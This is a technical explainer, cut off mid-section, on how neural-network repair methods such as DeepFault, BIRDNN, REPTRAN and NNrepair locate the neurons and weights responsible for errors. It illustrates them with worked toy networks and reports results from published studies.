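# Locating the neurons and weights behind a neural network's errors

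## What does it mean to say that certain neurons or weights cause an error?

Fault localisation for neural networks is a family of techniques for finding the parts of a trained network that produce its mistakes. A network has thousands to billions of adjustable numbers and usually answers most inputs correctly, so anyone correcting the remaining errors has to decide which numbers to change. The techniques give each part a suspiciousness score, which is higher for parts more likely to be at fault. A second procedure, called repair, then changes the highest-scoring parts and leaves the rest alone. The name and the basic idea come from debugging ordinary computer programs. Most of the work comes from software engineering, and a smaller share comes from interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network as it computes an answer.

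The usual alternative to changing specific neurons or weights is to retrain the whole network with more or better data. Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023) argue in *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation* that retraining can be expensive, that the original training data are not always public, and that updating every parameter indiscriminately can introduce new errors. A small, targeted change would avoid these problems, provided that specific neurons or weights are responsible for the error.

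### Neurons, weights and samples

A neural network consists of neurons arranged in layers. Each neuron takes the outputs of the neurons in the layer before it, multiplies each by a weight, and adds up the products together with a constant, the bias. Usman, Gopinath and colleagues (2021), in *NNrepair*, write the sum for a neuron N on an input X as

N(X) = w₁·N₁(X) + w₂·N₂(X) + … + b

where N₁, N₂ and so on are the neurons of the previous layer, the w's are the weights on the connections from them, and b is the bias. The neuron then passes this sum through an activation function. A common one, ReLU, outputs the sum if it is positive and 0 otherwise. The output is the neuron's activation on that input. The last layer produces the numbers that decide the answer. In a classifier, the class with the highest number wins.

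Training sets a network's weights by changing them in small steps that lower the loss, which measures how far the network's output is from the right answer. The gradient of the loss determines the direction of each step. For each weight, it gives the rate at which the loss would rise or fall if that weight changed slightly.

A negative sample is an input on which the trained network behaves wrongly, and a positive sample is one on which it behaves correctly and should continue to. These terms describe the network's behaviour rather than the class of the input, so a scan with a tumour that the network misses is a negative sample, although a doctor would call the scan positive. What counts as wrong depends on the chosen standard. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, apply one method to networks that treat men and women differently, networks with a backdoor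 (a hidden trigger that forces a chosen answer) and networks that violate a safety rule. In the first case, the defect is a difference in rates between the two groups, and no single answer has to be wrong on its own.

Two numbers describe how well a repair went. Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Arachne*, define them as follows:

- repair rate = negative samples that the repair corrects ÷ all negative samples
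- break rate = positive samples that the repair spoils ÷ all positive samples

The repair rate is a fraction of the wrong answers, while the break rate is a fraction of the right ones, which are far more numerous in a good network. If a network is right on 9,000 of 10,000 inputs, a repair rate of 10% corrects 100 answers and a break rate of 1% spoils 90. At a break rate of 1.2%, the repair spoils 108 answers and leaves the network worse than before. Some studies therefore count differently. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) uses a "negative flip rate", the number of spoilt answers divided by the number of test inputs.

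A repair method's correction rate is of little use without its negative flip rate, which measures how often it spoils correct answers. In a comparison of 16 methods, those that corrected more errors usually also spoilt more correct answers. At one end, Editable Training, which retrains a network so that later edits come easily, corrected 36.49% of errors on average, with a negative flip rate of 12.39%. At the other, GenMuNN, which makes random changes to suspicious weights, spoilt almost no correct answers but corrected no errors on four of the five datasets.

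### The idea from debugging

A programmer who has a failing program usually also has a set of tests, some of which pass. Spectrum-based fault localisation records which lines of code each test executes. The intuition, as *Extending Delta Debugging Minimization for Spectrum-Based Fault Localization* (2026) puts it, is that the lines to suspect are those that many failing tests and few passing tests execute. Tarantula, a formula from 2002, turns this into a score for each line:

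score = (share of failing tests that run the line) ÷ (share of failing tests that run it + share of passing tests that run it)

Suppose 5 tests fail and 20 pass. A line that runs in 4 of the failing tests and 2 of the passing ones scores 0.8 ÷ (0.8 + 0.1), or about 0.89. A line that runs in all 25 tests scores 1 ÷ (1 + 1), or 0.5, even if it contains the bug.

That last case is a known weakness. Smytzek and Zeller (2026), in *How do Execution Features Improve Statistical Fault Localization?*, tested five such formulas on 310 real bugs in Python programs. On average, the formulas ranked a line from the official fix first for about 15% of the bugs. Weighting the scores with richer information about each run, such as the values of variables and the conditions that held, raised this only to 16%. They attribute the failure to a lack of evidence, since 72% of the bugs had only one failing test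 and a single failing run differs from the passing runs in a great many features. Some of those features are causes and others are symptoms, and comparing the runs isn't enough to show which are which.

So the borrowed idea is far from reliable on the programs it was designed for. When researchers apply it to networks, they treat neurons or weights as the lines of code, negative samples as the failing tests and positive samples as the passing ones. Eniser, Gerasimou and Sen (2019) say they were the first to do this, in *DeepFault*, and they changed the goal slightly. Because a network's output adds up the contributions of many neurons, they look for a set of suspicious neurons and consider the search for one defective neuron to be of limited value.

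### Why a network is harder

When a program fails, it is because somebody wrote something wrong, such as "greater than" where "greater than or equal" was needed. A network's weights come from training rather than from a programmer, and everyone expects training to leave some errors. A network that is right 95% of the time may be exactly what a sound training process yields. Sohn and colleagues recognize this difficulty and leave open whether a misbehaving network contains a "fault" at all, but they keep the word for convenience.

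We can also rule out a line of a program as a cause of a crash if it did not run and nothing that ran depends on it. But in a fully connected network, every neuron feeds every neuron in the next layer on every input. Sun and colleagues conclude that a wrong decision may therefore be the collective result of all the neurons, and that blaming all of them doesn't help anyone choose what to change. According to You and colleagues, methods that work on single neurons assume that a few badly trained ones are responsible. That assumption may be false for any particular error.

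Changing even one weight out of millions may also alter a network's answers across all its inputs. A programmer can often put a fix behind a condition so that it runs only in the case that failed, but a weight has no such condition. *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization* (2021) gives a small example in which changing one weight from 0.01 to 0.02 corrects a misclassified point but also flips the label of another point that had been right. *Sound and Complete Neural Network Repair with Minimality and Locality Guarantees* (2021) makes the general point that restricting a repair to a few weights, or to one layer, doesn't limit how much the network's answers change.

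### Three neurons, four samples

In a toy network, three hidden neurons, A, B and C, feed a single score s, which is the sum of their activations, each multiplied by the neuron's outgoing weight. The score should be above 0 on each of four samples. The two positive samples produce identical activations, and so do the two negative samples.

| Neuron | Outgoing weight | Activation on positives | Activation on negatives | Contribution to s on positives | Contribution to s on negatives |
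|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| B | −2 | 1 | 2 | −2 | −4 |
| C | 3 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| **Score s** | | | | **1** | **−1** |

B produces the error. Its contribution falls from −2 on the positives to −4 on the negatives, which accounts for the whole drop in s from 1 to −1. We can confirm this with an intervention, which means setting a neuron or weight to a chosen value and watching the output. Holding B's activation at 1 on the negative samples, its value on the positives, raises s to 1. Holding A's activation at 0, its value on the positives, leaves s at −1 on the negative samples because A's outgoing weight is 0, so its activation doesn't affect the score.

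This verdict depends on a comparison with the positives. C contributes 3 to every sample, right or wrong, so it cannot explain why the network fails on some samples and succeeds on others. Without that comparison, one could instead blame C's weight for being too small to outweigh B, since raising it from 3 to anything above 4 would bring all four scores above 0.

Now the repairs. The obvious one weakens B, and a less obvious one puts A to use.

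| Change | s on positives | s on negatives |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | −1 |
| B's weight from −2 to −1 | 2 | 1 |
| A's weight from 0 to 0.5 | 1 | 1 |

Both changes work, but the change to B also raises the score of the positive samples from 1 to 2. That does no harm here, although in a real network the same weight affects thousands of other inputs, some of which may need a low score. The change to A doesn't affect the positives, because A's activation on them is 0. It can also be smaller, since A's weight has to rise by just over 0.25 to correct the negatives, while B's has to rise by more than 0.5.

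A therefore did not cause the error, since its activation had no effect on the score before the repair. It is still the better place to repair the error because it is active on exactly the samples that the network gets wrong. This advantage may not hold beyond these four samples. If A is also active on another positive sample, the new weight will shift that sample's score by half of A's activation.

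### The cause and the best place for a change

The part that caused an error may not be the best part to change to repair it. Research on ordinary programs already distinguishes the two. *Beep* (2021) uses "fault localization" for finding code related to a failure and "fix localization" for finding the code that must change. The survey *Obstacles in Fully Automatic Program Repair* (2020) also splits localisation into finding the faulty statement and finding the "fix locus", which it describes as the statements that the fault influences. Smytzek and Zeller note that the place where a program's state first goes wrong may differ from the place that a fix needs to target.

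The best-known evidence in neural networks comes from language models. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) took 652 facts that the model GPT-J completes correctly, such as "Paris is located in France". To find where the model holds each fact, they used Causal Tracing. This method adds random noise to the subject of the sentence so that the model loses the answer, then restores the internal values around one layer from a clean run and measures how much of the right answer's probability returns. They then overwrote each fact by editing the weights of a single layer, and repeated this for several layers.

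Edits generally did not work better where tracing found the fact, which suggests that locating a cause does not identify the best place for a change. The correlation between edit success and the tracing result was slightly negative (−0.13) at layer 6, the editing method's default, and near zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in success, and adding the tracing result raised this to 94.8%.

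This is limited evidence about repair, because Hase and colleagues replaced true facts with false ones rather than correcting errors, and they compared whole layers, which are much coarser than neurons or weights. The result also varies with the model. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same kind of comparison for two models that fill in masked words step by step instead of writing from left to right. In LLaDA, the layers that mattered most for recalling a fact were also the best to edit, with a correlation of 0.98. In Dream, the correlation was only 0.33, because edits kept working well in layers where the causal effect had already faded. The parts with the largest causal effect can therefore be the best ones to edit, but confirming this requires trying the edits.

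Even within one small network, the right place to make a repair can differ from error to error. Usman and colleagues give the example of a classifier with two hidden layers of two neurons each. They correct one misclassified input by changing a weight between the hidden layers from −1.5 to −1.9. A repair at that layer does not correct a second error, because the misclassified input activates the same neurons there as a nearby input that the network classifies correctly. They instead correct this error at the output, by changing a weight from 1.5 to 1.6.

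The distinction affects how to judge a localisation method. Localisation precision is how closely the selected neurons or weights match those that cause the failure. In the toy network, a method that selects B has perfect precision, while one that selects A has none but leads to the repair that has no side effects on the positives.

### Two stages at which to protect the positives

A method can take the positive samples into account when it scores the neurons or weights and when it searches for their new values. Some methods, including Arachne, do both. In scoring, the method prefers parts that matter to the negatives and matter little to the positives. A score that compares activations on the two groups ranks A first, with 4 against 0. In repair, the positives enter the objective, the quantity that the search tries to optimise. Usman and colleagues write that negative examples "guide" the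 repair and positive examples "constrain" it. Liang and colleagues call the general demand the minimal patch requirement, and note that some methods meet it by keeping the weights close to their old values and others by keeping the accuracy close to its old level.

The first stage is still needed even though the second-stage search checks the positives and rejects any change that spoils them, because the search can fail if the first stage selects the wrong weights. One more sample in the toy network shows this. Suppose A, B and C have activations 0, 2 and 1 on it, so that s is −1, and the correct score is below 0. The sample is therefore a positive, and B and C have the same activations on it as on the negatives. Any change to the weights of B and C moves the scores of the new sample and the negatives by the same amount, so no such change can lift the negatives above 0 and keep the new sample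 below 0. If the scoring stage selected only B, the search will fail no matter how its objective protects the positives. Setting A's weight to 0.5 does work, because the negatives then score 1 and the new sample stays at −1.

But the search could have found A by itself if the scoring stage had passed it all three weights. Precise localisation would then have saved some computation without improving the repair.

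## Which neurons behave differently when the network is wrong?

Among methods that look for suspicious neurons, those that record activations need the least compute. They run the network once on each positive and negative sample, store every neuron's output, and compare the two groups. They need no gradients or interventions, because the network already computes these activations to produce its answer. Some methods only count how often a neuron is active, while others also use how large its activation is.

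### Counting how often a neuron is active

A line of code either runs in a test or doesn't, but a neuron outputs a number on every input. To carry spectrum-based fault localisation over to networks, Eniser and colleagues therefore had to decide when a neuron counts as having run. Their method, DeepFault, treats a neuron as active if its activation exceeds a fixed threshold. For each neuron it keeps four counts, which they call the neuron's hit spectrum:

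- aₙ, the number of negative samples on which the neuron is active
- aₚ, the number of positive samples on which it is active
- iₙ, the number of negative samples on which it is inactive
- iₚ, the number of positive samples on which it is inactive

DeepFault scores only the neurons in hidden layers, which lie between the input and the output. Input neurons hold the data, so they cannot be at fault, and output neurons mostly add up what they receive. The method turns the four counts into a suspiciousness score using Tarantula or one of two other software debugging formulas, Ochiai and D*. These formulas can score the same neuron differently. Suppose a network has 100 negatives and 900 positives. Neuron X is active on 1 negative and no positives, and neuron Y is active on 90 negatives and 90 positives.

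| Formula | Score | Neuron X | Neuron Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tarantula | [aₙ ÷ (aₙ + iₙ)] ÷ [aₙ ÷ (aₙ + iₙ) + aₚ ÷ (aₚ + iₚ)] | 1 | 0.9 |
| Ochiai | aₙ ÷ √[(aₙ + iₙ) × (aₙ + aₚ)] | 0.1 | 0.67 |
| D* | aₙ³ ÷ (aₚ + iₙ) | 0.01 | 7,290 |

Tarantula ranks X first, although X is inactive on 99 of the 100 errors and cannot account for them. Ochiai and D* also score a neuron higher for being active on many errors, so they rank Y first. The exponent in D* is adjustable, and Eniser and colleagues used 3, a common choice in debugging.

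DeepFault then sorts the neurons by score and keeps the top k. If two neurons tie, it ranks the one closer to the output higher. It runs the analysis separately for each class, since inputs of the same class tend to activate the same neurons.

### Raising the suspicious neurons

Eniser and colleagues used the scores to synthesise new inputs on which the network fails, not to repair the network. They started from an image that the network classified correctly and computed how each suspicious neuron's activation would change with each pixel. They averaged these gradients over the suspicious neurons and shifted the pixels in the resulting direction, by at most 10% of the pixel range. If the network misclassified the altered image, they took this as evidence that the suspicious neurons had poorly trained weights.

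They tried this on six small networks, three that classify handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset and three that classify photographs of ten kinds of object from CIFAR-10. For comparison, they repeated the procedure with randomly chosen neurons, spread over the layers in roughly the same way as the suspicious ones.

On one of the MNIST networks, raising the activation of the ten most suspicious neurons cut accuracy to between 20% and 23%, depending on the formula used to rank them, while doing the same to ten random neurons cut it only to 75%. The CIFAR-10 results were less consistent. On one network, accuracy fell to 20% with Tarantula's top ten neurons and to 16% with Ochiai's, but stayed at 90% with D*'s, compared with 79% for random neurons. Across the CIFAR-10 networks, D* did not differ significantly from random choice. In the one CIFAR-10 network whose layers were examined, most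 of the neurons selected by D* were near the input, unlike those selected by Tarantula.

These results are evidence that Tarantula and Ochiai find neurons with more influence than average, but not that those neurons caused the original errors. Altering an image of a 1 to activate a neuron that correctly detects closed loops would also help make the network classify it as an 8. The procedure can't isolate the chosen neurons either. Eniser and colleagues found that the altered images often raised the activations of the next most suspicious neurons as well, which may be why accuracy depended so little on k. A more direct test would be to hold the suspicious neurons at their usual values on the negative samples and see whether the errors disappear.

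GenMuNN uses spectrum scores for repair, and it failed on most datasets in the comparison by You and colleagues. The experiment did not vary the ranking and the random weight changes separately, so the failures may come from the weight changes rather than the ranking.

### Scoring chains of neurons

DeepFault scores each neuron separately, although an error passes through several layers before it reaches the output. *Path Analysis for Effective Fault Localization in Deep Neural Networks* (Hashemifar, Parsa and Kalaee, 2023) describes a four-step method that looks for suspicious chains of neurons instead.

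1. It traces the output score back through the network with layer-wise relevance propagation. Each neuron k divides its relevance R(k) among the neurons that feed it, in proportion to what each one added to its sum. A neuron j with activation xⱼ and weight wⱼₖ to neuron k therefore receives R(j) = Σₖ [xⱼwⱼₖ ÷ Σᵢ xᵢwᵢₖ] × R(k). The relevances in every layer add up to the output score.
2. In each layer, it keeps the critical neurons for that input. These are the smallest set whose relevances add up to more than a chosen fraction of the output score, which was 70% in the experiments.
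3. It computes spectrum scores for the critical neurons with Tarantula, Ochiai or a third formula, Barinel, which equals aₙ ÷ (aₙ + aₚ).
4. It takes the k highest-scoring neurons in each layer and links them into a suspect path.

Calculating relevance requires the network's weights and a backward pass through the network, as well as the recorded activations. Hashemifar and colleagues warn that finding the paths may take a great deal of computation in larger networks.

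The paths were tested the way DeepFault tested neurons, by synthesising inputs that activate them. The procedure works through the layers in order and tries to keep the earlier neurons active while raising the activation of later ones. On the largest CIFAR-10 network, with Tarantula scores and k set to 50, accuracy on the synthesised inputs was 31% for the path method and 86% for DeepFault. On one MNIST network with k set to 1, DeepFault's inputs lowered accuracy more, to 38% against 48% for the path method. The comparison is also uneven, because on MNIST the path method altered the images 1.4 to 2.2 times as much as DeepFault did, and a larger alteration can lower accuracy by itself.

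Hashemifar and colleagues summarise their results as a "fault detection rate" of 96.75%, against 89.90% for DeepFault. This rate is the share of misclassified synthetic inputs that activate the suspect path, averaged over six networks and three values of k. It does not measure localisation precision. The corresponding average for all synthetic inputs, including those that the network still classified correctly, is 96.9%. The suspect path was therefore active about as often when the network was right as when it was wrong, so the high rate mainly confirms that the procedure for activating the path worked.

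### Comparing the size of activations

Counting activations ignores their size, so a neuron that outputs 0.1 on the positives and 50 on the negatives counts as active on both. BIRDNN, the method of Liang and colleagues, uses the output values instead. Its premise is that a neuron that behaves very differently on the negatives should be changed to behave as it does on the positives.

They tested it on ACAS Xu, a set of 45 small networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. Each network takes five numbers that describe an encounter and scores five possible manoeuvres. Each safety rule specifies a region of inputs and the region in which their outputs must lie. Earlier verification work had found that 35 of the 45 networks break at least one rule.

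A region contains infinitely many inputs, so BIRDNN draws random samples from the regions where a network breaks a rule. Samples whose outputs satisfy the rule are positives, and the rest are negatives. When the network breaks the rule everywhere in a region, there are no positives, so BIRDNN widens the region slightly. An input variable's range of l to u becomes l − δ to u + δ, where δ is as small as possible while still yielding enough positives.

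Liang and colleagues justify this by assuming that the network behaves similarly just outside the region. But all the negatives then come from inside the original region and all the positives from outside it, so a neuron can score highly because it responds to where an input lies, even if that is unrelated to the error.

Random sampling also gives an estimate of how well the repaired network will obey the rule across the sampled region. If a share q of the samples are positives, the repair rate is u and the break rate is v, then the share of inputs on which the repaired network obeys the rule is about

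q(1 − v) + (1 − q)u

With 90% positives, a repair rate of 50% and a break rate of 1%, this comes to 0.891 + 0.05, or about 94%.

To locate the fault, BIRDNN compares every negative sample with every positive one. For a neuron with activation a(x) on input x, the responsibility score is

R = Σₓ Σᵧ |a(x) − a(y)|

where x runs over the negatives and y over the positives. The method ranks the neurons by this score, selects the top r, and searches for new values for their weights. In the main experiments r was 10.

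The search uses particle swarm optimisation. It starts with 20 candidate settings of the weights and, in each round, moves every candidate towards both its own best setting so far and the best found by any candidate, with some randomness. The goal is to minimise a weighted sum of the share of negatives that still break the rule (weight 0.6) and the loss of performance on the positives (weight 0.4). The search stops after 100 rounds, or earlier if 10 rounds in a row bring no improvement.

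Liang and colleagues repaired three ACAS Xu networks in this way, using 10,000 negatives and 10,000 positives for each. On fresh samples, the repaired networks handled every negative correctly and lost no positives. But the repairs worked almost as well when the neurons had to come from a single layer, whichever layer it was, so this success is weak evidence that the ten neurons were the right ones.

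### A shortcut that changes the scores

With 10,000 samples in each group, the responsibility score requires 100 million differences for every neuron. Liang and colleagues therefore also give a faster formula, which adds up the activations in each group first and then takes one difference:

R′ = |Σₓ a(x) − Σᵧ a(y)|

They introduce it as a gain in efficiency, but it measures something else. A few small cases make this clear.

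| Activations on negatives | Activations on positives | All pairs (R) | Faster formula (R′) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 2 | 1, 1 | 4 | 0 |
| 2, 2 | 1, 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 0, 10 | 0, 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | 0 | 2 |

Suppose a neuron outputs 0 and 2 on the two negatives and 1 on both positives, so that no negative output matches a positive one. Its pairwise score is 4, but the faster formula gives 0 because the deviations cancel. The faster formula also depends on how many samples each group contains. With one negative and three positives, a neuron that outputs 1 on every input scores 2, even though its output is unrelated to the errors. Dividing each sum by the number of samples in its group would correct this dependence on group size, which has no effect when the groups are equal, as in the ACAS Xu experiments.

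The pairwise score has its own flaw, because it favors neurons whose outputs vary a lot. A neuron that outputs 0 and 10 on the negatives and 0 and 10 on the positives behaves identically on both groups, but its pairwise score is 20, five times that of a neuron that outputs 2 on every negative and 1 on every positive. The faster formula correctly ranks the second neuron higher.

With n samples in each group, n × R′ never exceeds R. The two are equal only if every activation on one group is at least as high as every activation on the other. When a neuron's activations on the two groups overlap, as they usually will in a real network, the formulas can produce different rankings.

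The ACAS Xu experiments probably used the faster calculation, because localisation took less than 0.1 seconds on a laptop and computing hundreds of millions of differences would have taken longer. The intervention-based method CARE took 36 to 41 seconds. The shortcut isn't strictly necessary, though, because if we sort a neuron's activations first, we can use running totals to get the exact pairwise score in a small fraction of the time it takes to compute every difference.

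### A difference in activation is not an influence on the output

All these scores measure how a neuron's activation differs between right and wrong answers, but not whether the difference affects the answer. In the toy network of three neurons, A's activation rises from 0 on the positives to 4 on the negatives but never reaches the output. B's rises from 1 to 2 and causes the errors, while C's stays at 1.

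| Score | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| BIRDNN, all pairs | 16 | 4 | 0 |
| BIRDNN, faster formula | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| Tarantula, threshold 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Ochiai, threshold 0 | 1 | 0.71 | 0.71 |

Every method ranks A first, although A has no effect on the output. The spectrum formulas also fail to separate B from C, because both neurons are active on all four samples. Moving the threshold to 1.5 would separate them, since B would then be active only on the negatives. Tarantula would then give B a score of 1, the same as A. BIRDNN needs no threshold and ranks B above C but below A.

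An outgoing weight of exactly 0 is rare in a trained network, but a neuron can have little influence for other reasons. Its effects on two later neurons may cancel out, or the neurons it feeds may be inactive on those inputs, so that a small change in its output goes no further. A neuron can also differ between the groups because the inputs themselves differ. If a network fails mostly on dark photographs, every neuron that responds to brightness will look suspicious, including those that play no part in the errors. Smytzek and Zeller met the same difficulty in ordinary programs. *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025) similarly argues that conventional repair techniques, such as fine-tuning and removing weights, rely on correlations rather than causes and that their fixes often fail to generalise.

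BIRDNN's scores also depend on the scale of each neuron's activations, which can change without affecting the network's behaviour. With ReLU neurons, we can multiply all the weights into B and its bias by 10, and divide its outgoing weight by 10. B's activations become 10 and 20, but the network's outputs stay the same. B's pairwise score still rises from 4 to 40, which puts B above A. The ranking is now correct, but for a reason unrelated to the error. Scaling each neuron's activations to a common range before comparing them would remove this effect, but A would still have a high score.

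This objection is more serious for finding causes than for repair, since A is the better place to repair the toy network. An activation score may therefore find a good place to repair even when it misses the cause, but only if the repair method can change A's outgoing weights. Changing its incoming weights would do nothing, because the output would still multiply A's activation by 0.

### Adding a neuron's contribution

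One remedy is to combine the activations with a measure of influence, as path analysis does with relevance. In the toy network, A's relevance, its activation times its weight, is 0, so A is never critical. On the negatives, B pushes the score towards the wrong answer by 4 and C pushes it the other way by 3, so B is critical. On the positives, C pushes towards the right answer and B pushes against it, so C is critical. If we count a neuron as active only when it is critical, Tarantula gives B a score of 1 and C a score of 0, which is correct. A network with many layers is harder because the rule for dividing relevance is a convention, not a test of what would happen if a neuron's activation changed.

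Ishimoto, Arcaini and colleagues (2026), in *REPTRAN*, combine activations with influence for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. They work on the feed-forward part of a transformer layer, in which one set of weights leads into a row of neurons and another set leads out. Their activation score for a neuron is the product of two terms, each rescaled to lie between 0 and 1:

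- the neuron's average activation on the negatives
- the difference between the positives and the negatives in how much the neuron varies, both by itself and together with the other neurons in the row

They then multiply this score by two measures from Arachne, which are calculated for each weight: the weight's influence on the output and the gradient of the loss. An outgoing weight of 0 can therefore no longer top the list just because its neuron behaves differently on the negatives.

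The activation score is less reliable by itself. In the toy network, no neuron varies within either group, so the difference in variation is 0 for all three and the score cannot rank them. The experiments also had only 14 to 56 negatives for each type of error, so the estimates are noisy. Because the score adds up absolute values, this noise makes the negatives look more variable than they are.

Even so, the activation score appears to help. Ishimoto and colleagues repaired an image-classifying transformer on 18 sets of errors and compared their method with a version of Arachne that chose the same number of weights without the activation score. Their method corrected more errors at all four weight counts they tried. With 472 weights, its repair rate averaged 74.7% and its break rate 1.5%, compared with 8.3% and 0.2% for 472 randomly chosen weights.

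These percentages understate the side effects because the repair rate covers only the one type of error that each repair targeted. In the best case, the repair corrected 20 of 21 targeted test images, but it also spoilt about 80 of roughly 9,100 correct answers, a break rate of 0.9%.

In *Interpretability based Neural Network Repair*, Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2024) present INNER, a method that uses a probe to estimate how much each neuron contributes to the unwanted behaviour. In interpretability, a probe is usually a small classifier that researchers train to read some property from a network's hidden activations. According to You and colleagues, INNER searches the hidden layers for influential features, selects the neurons behind the faulty behaviour, and adjusts them so that the features of abnormal inputs line up with those of normal ones. Chen and colleagues tested it on backdoors,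 on inputs that an attacker had slightly altered, and on ordinary wrong predictions.

Judging contribution is the right aim, but a probe only partly answers the objection, because it can show that a layer contains information about the error but not that the rest of the network uses it. In the toy network, a probe trained to separate negatives from positives would rely mainly on A, where the gap between the groups is 4, rather than on B, where it is 1. To rule out A, a researcher would have to take account of the network's later weights when using the probe, or change A's activation and confirm that the output stays the same.

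The results for repair are mixed. Chen and colleagues report that INNER preserves accuracy, fairness and robustness. In the comparison by You and colleagues, it was in the best group of methods for fairness and the second-best for correcting errors, but among the worst for overall accuracy and for keeping correct answers correct. Chen and colleagues also found that other repair methods improved when they used the neurons INNER selected. This is good evidence that these neurons are useful ones to change, but it doesn't show that they caused the errors, because A would pass the same test in the toy network despite having no part in the error.

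## Can the activation patterns of correct answers show what went wrong?

The methods so far pool the negative samples and compare their activations with those of the positives. NNrepair, by Usman and colleagues, instead learns a rule that many correctly classified inputs of a class satisfy, such as "neuron 4 is on and neuron 9 is off". For each input of that class that the network misclassified, it then looks for the neurons that break the rule.

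### Learning a rule for correct answers

These rules are activation patterns. An activation pattern specifies which neurons in a layer must be on (activation above 0) and which must be off (activation 0). The remaining neurons can be in either state.

NNrepair takes its patterns from a technique that Gopinath, Converse and colleagues (2019) introduced in *Property Inference for Deep Neural Networks*. They run the network on a large set of inputs, record which neurons in one layer are on for each input, and label each record with the class the network predicts. They then train a decision tree to predict that class from the record. The learning algorithm picks the neuron whose state best separates the classes, splits the inputs by whether that neuron is on or off, and splits each group again in the same way. Each path from the top of the tree to a final group is an activation pattern. Gopinath,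 Converse and colleagues keep only the paths whose final group contains a single predicted class.

The support of a pattern is the number of inputs that satisfy it. In a small example from the paper, a layer has two neurons and the network answers "1" on three of five inputs. On two of those three, the first neuron is on and the second is off. No other input has these states, so these states form a pattern for class 1 with a support of 2. Both neurons are on for the third input, but also for an input that the network puts in the other class. A rule that uses only whether each neuron is on or off can't separate those two inputs, although their activations differ in size.

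### From a broken rule to a suspicious weight

Usman and colleagues apply this to the dense (fully connected) layer just before the output. For each class, they choose the correct-answer pattern with the highest support. They treat a neuron as suspicious if its state on a negative sample contradicts the pattern for that sample's correct class. In their experiments, they selected between 1 and 10 neurons this way.

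Each of these neurons had 400 to 1,600 incoming connections, or edges, so a second step ranks them. For an edge with weight wᵢ from a neuron with activation Nᵢ(X), the score is

score = (mean of |Nᵢ(X) × wᵢ| over the negatives) − (mean of |Nᵢ(X) × wᵢ| over the positives)

An edge therefore scores highly if it carries a stronger signal when the network is wrong. NNrepair keeps the top 10% of edges and adds an unknown correction to each of their weights. It then uses a constraint solver, a program that searches for values satisfying a list of equations and inequalities, to find small corrections that make the inputs match the pattern. NNrepair does this separately for each class, producing a modified copy of the network, called an expert, each time. It then combines the experts, for example by voting or by averaging their corrections.

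### The two-layer example

The small classifier mentioned earlier shows how this works. It has two inputs, x₀ and x₁, and two hidden layers of two neurons each:

- N₀ = −x₀ + 2x₁ and N₁ = 0.5x₀ + x₁
- N₂ = 2N₀ − 1.5N₁ and N₃ = −0.5N₀ + 3N₁
- y₀ = −1.5N₂ + 2N₃ and y₁ = 2.5N₂ + 1.5N₃

The hidden neurons use ReLU. The network answers 0 if y₀ is greater than y₁, and 1 otherwise.

| Input | Right class | N₂ | N₃ | y₀ | y₁ | Answer |
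|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1, 1] | 0 | 0 | 4 | 8 | 6 | 0 |
| [1, 0] | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 3 | 2.25 | 0 |
| [0, 1] | 1 | 2.5 | 2 | 0.25 | 9.25 | 1 |
| [−1, 1] | 1 | 5.25 | 0 | −7.88 | 13.13 | 1 |
| [1.5, 2] | 0 | 0.88 | 7 | 12.69 | 12.69 | **1** |

N₂ is off and N₃ is on for both positives of class 0, so the pattern for class 0 is (off, on). The negative sample [1.5, 2] gives (on, on), which makes N₂ the suspicious neuron. Holding N₂ at 0 on that input supports this, because y₀ becomes 14, y₁ becomes 10.5, and the network answers correctly.

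N₂ has two incoming edges. The edge from N₀ carries a signal of 5 on the negative sample and 3 on average over the four positives, so it scores 2.0. The edge from N₁ carries 4.13 and 1.31, so it scores 2.81, and NNrepair selects it. N₂ switches off on the negative sample only if this edge's weight falls from −1.5 to about −1.82 or lower. The solver sets the weight to −1.9, which corrects the error and keeps the four positives correct.

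But NNrepair selected the edge from N₁, which pushes N₂ down by 4.13, even though the edge from N₀ turned N₂ on by pushing it up by 5. The score ignores the sign of each signal, so it favoured an edge that was already pushing N₂ the right way. Strengthening that edge still works as a repair. The ranking also depends on which positives we include. Against only the two positives of class 0, the edge from N₀ would score higher, at 4.0 compared with 2.63 for the edge from N₁.

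Matching the pattern also takes a larger change than fixing the error requires. The two outputs on [1.5, 2] are tied, so any reduction in N₂ gives the right answer, and a weight of −1.51 would have been enough. Under the rule, inputs with N₂ off and N₃ on belong to class 0, but that doesn't mean N₂ must be off for the network to answer 0.

### An error that breaks no rule

Usman and colleagues then give the repaired network the input [0.6, 1], which belongs to class 1. The network classifies it as 0, with y₀ at 5.91 and y₁ at 5.62. N₂ and N₃ are both on, as they are for the nearby positive example [0, 1], so no neuron differs from the pattern and the method finds nothing to repair in this layer.

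They turn to the last layer instead, where they need no activation pattern. The suspicious neuron is the output for the right class, y₁, and they rank its edges by the same score. The edge from N₂ scores −2.75 and the edge from N₃ scores 0.45. Raising the weight on the edge from N₃ from 1.5 to 1.6 lifts y₁ to 5.95, just above y₀.

In this case we know what caused the error, because the original network classified [0.6, 1] correctly. With the old weight of −1.5, N₂ is 0.85, y₀ is 5.13 and y₁ is 6.93. The first repair cut N₂ to 0.33, which was enough to change the answer but not to switch the neuron off. The fault is therefore the weight between N₁ and N₂, which is in the layer where the pattern reveals nothing. The last-layer repair compensates for this fault without correcting it. A weight of −1.83 would have corrected the first input while keeping the second correct.

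The solver's constraints for class 0 covered only inputs of class 0, so nothing in them favored −1.83. In the experiments too, the constraints for an inner-layer repair included only positives that satisfied the pattern of the class under repair. They did not protect positives of other classes, or positives of the same class that did not fit the pattern.

### How much a broken rule proves

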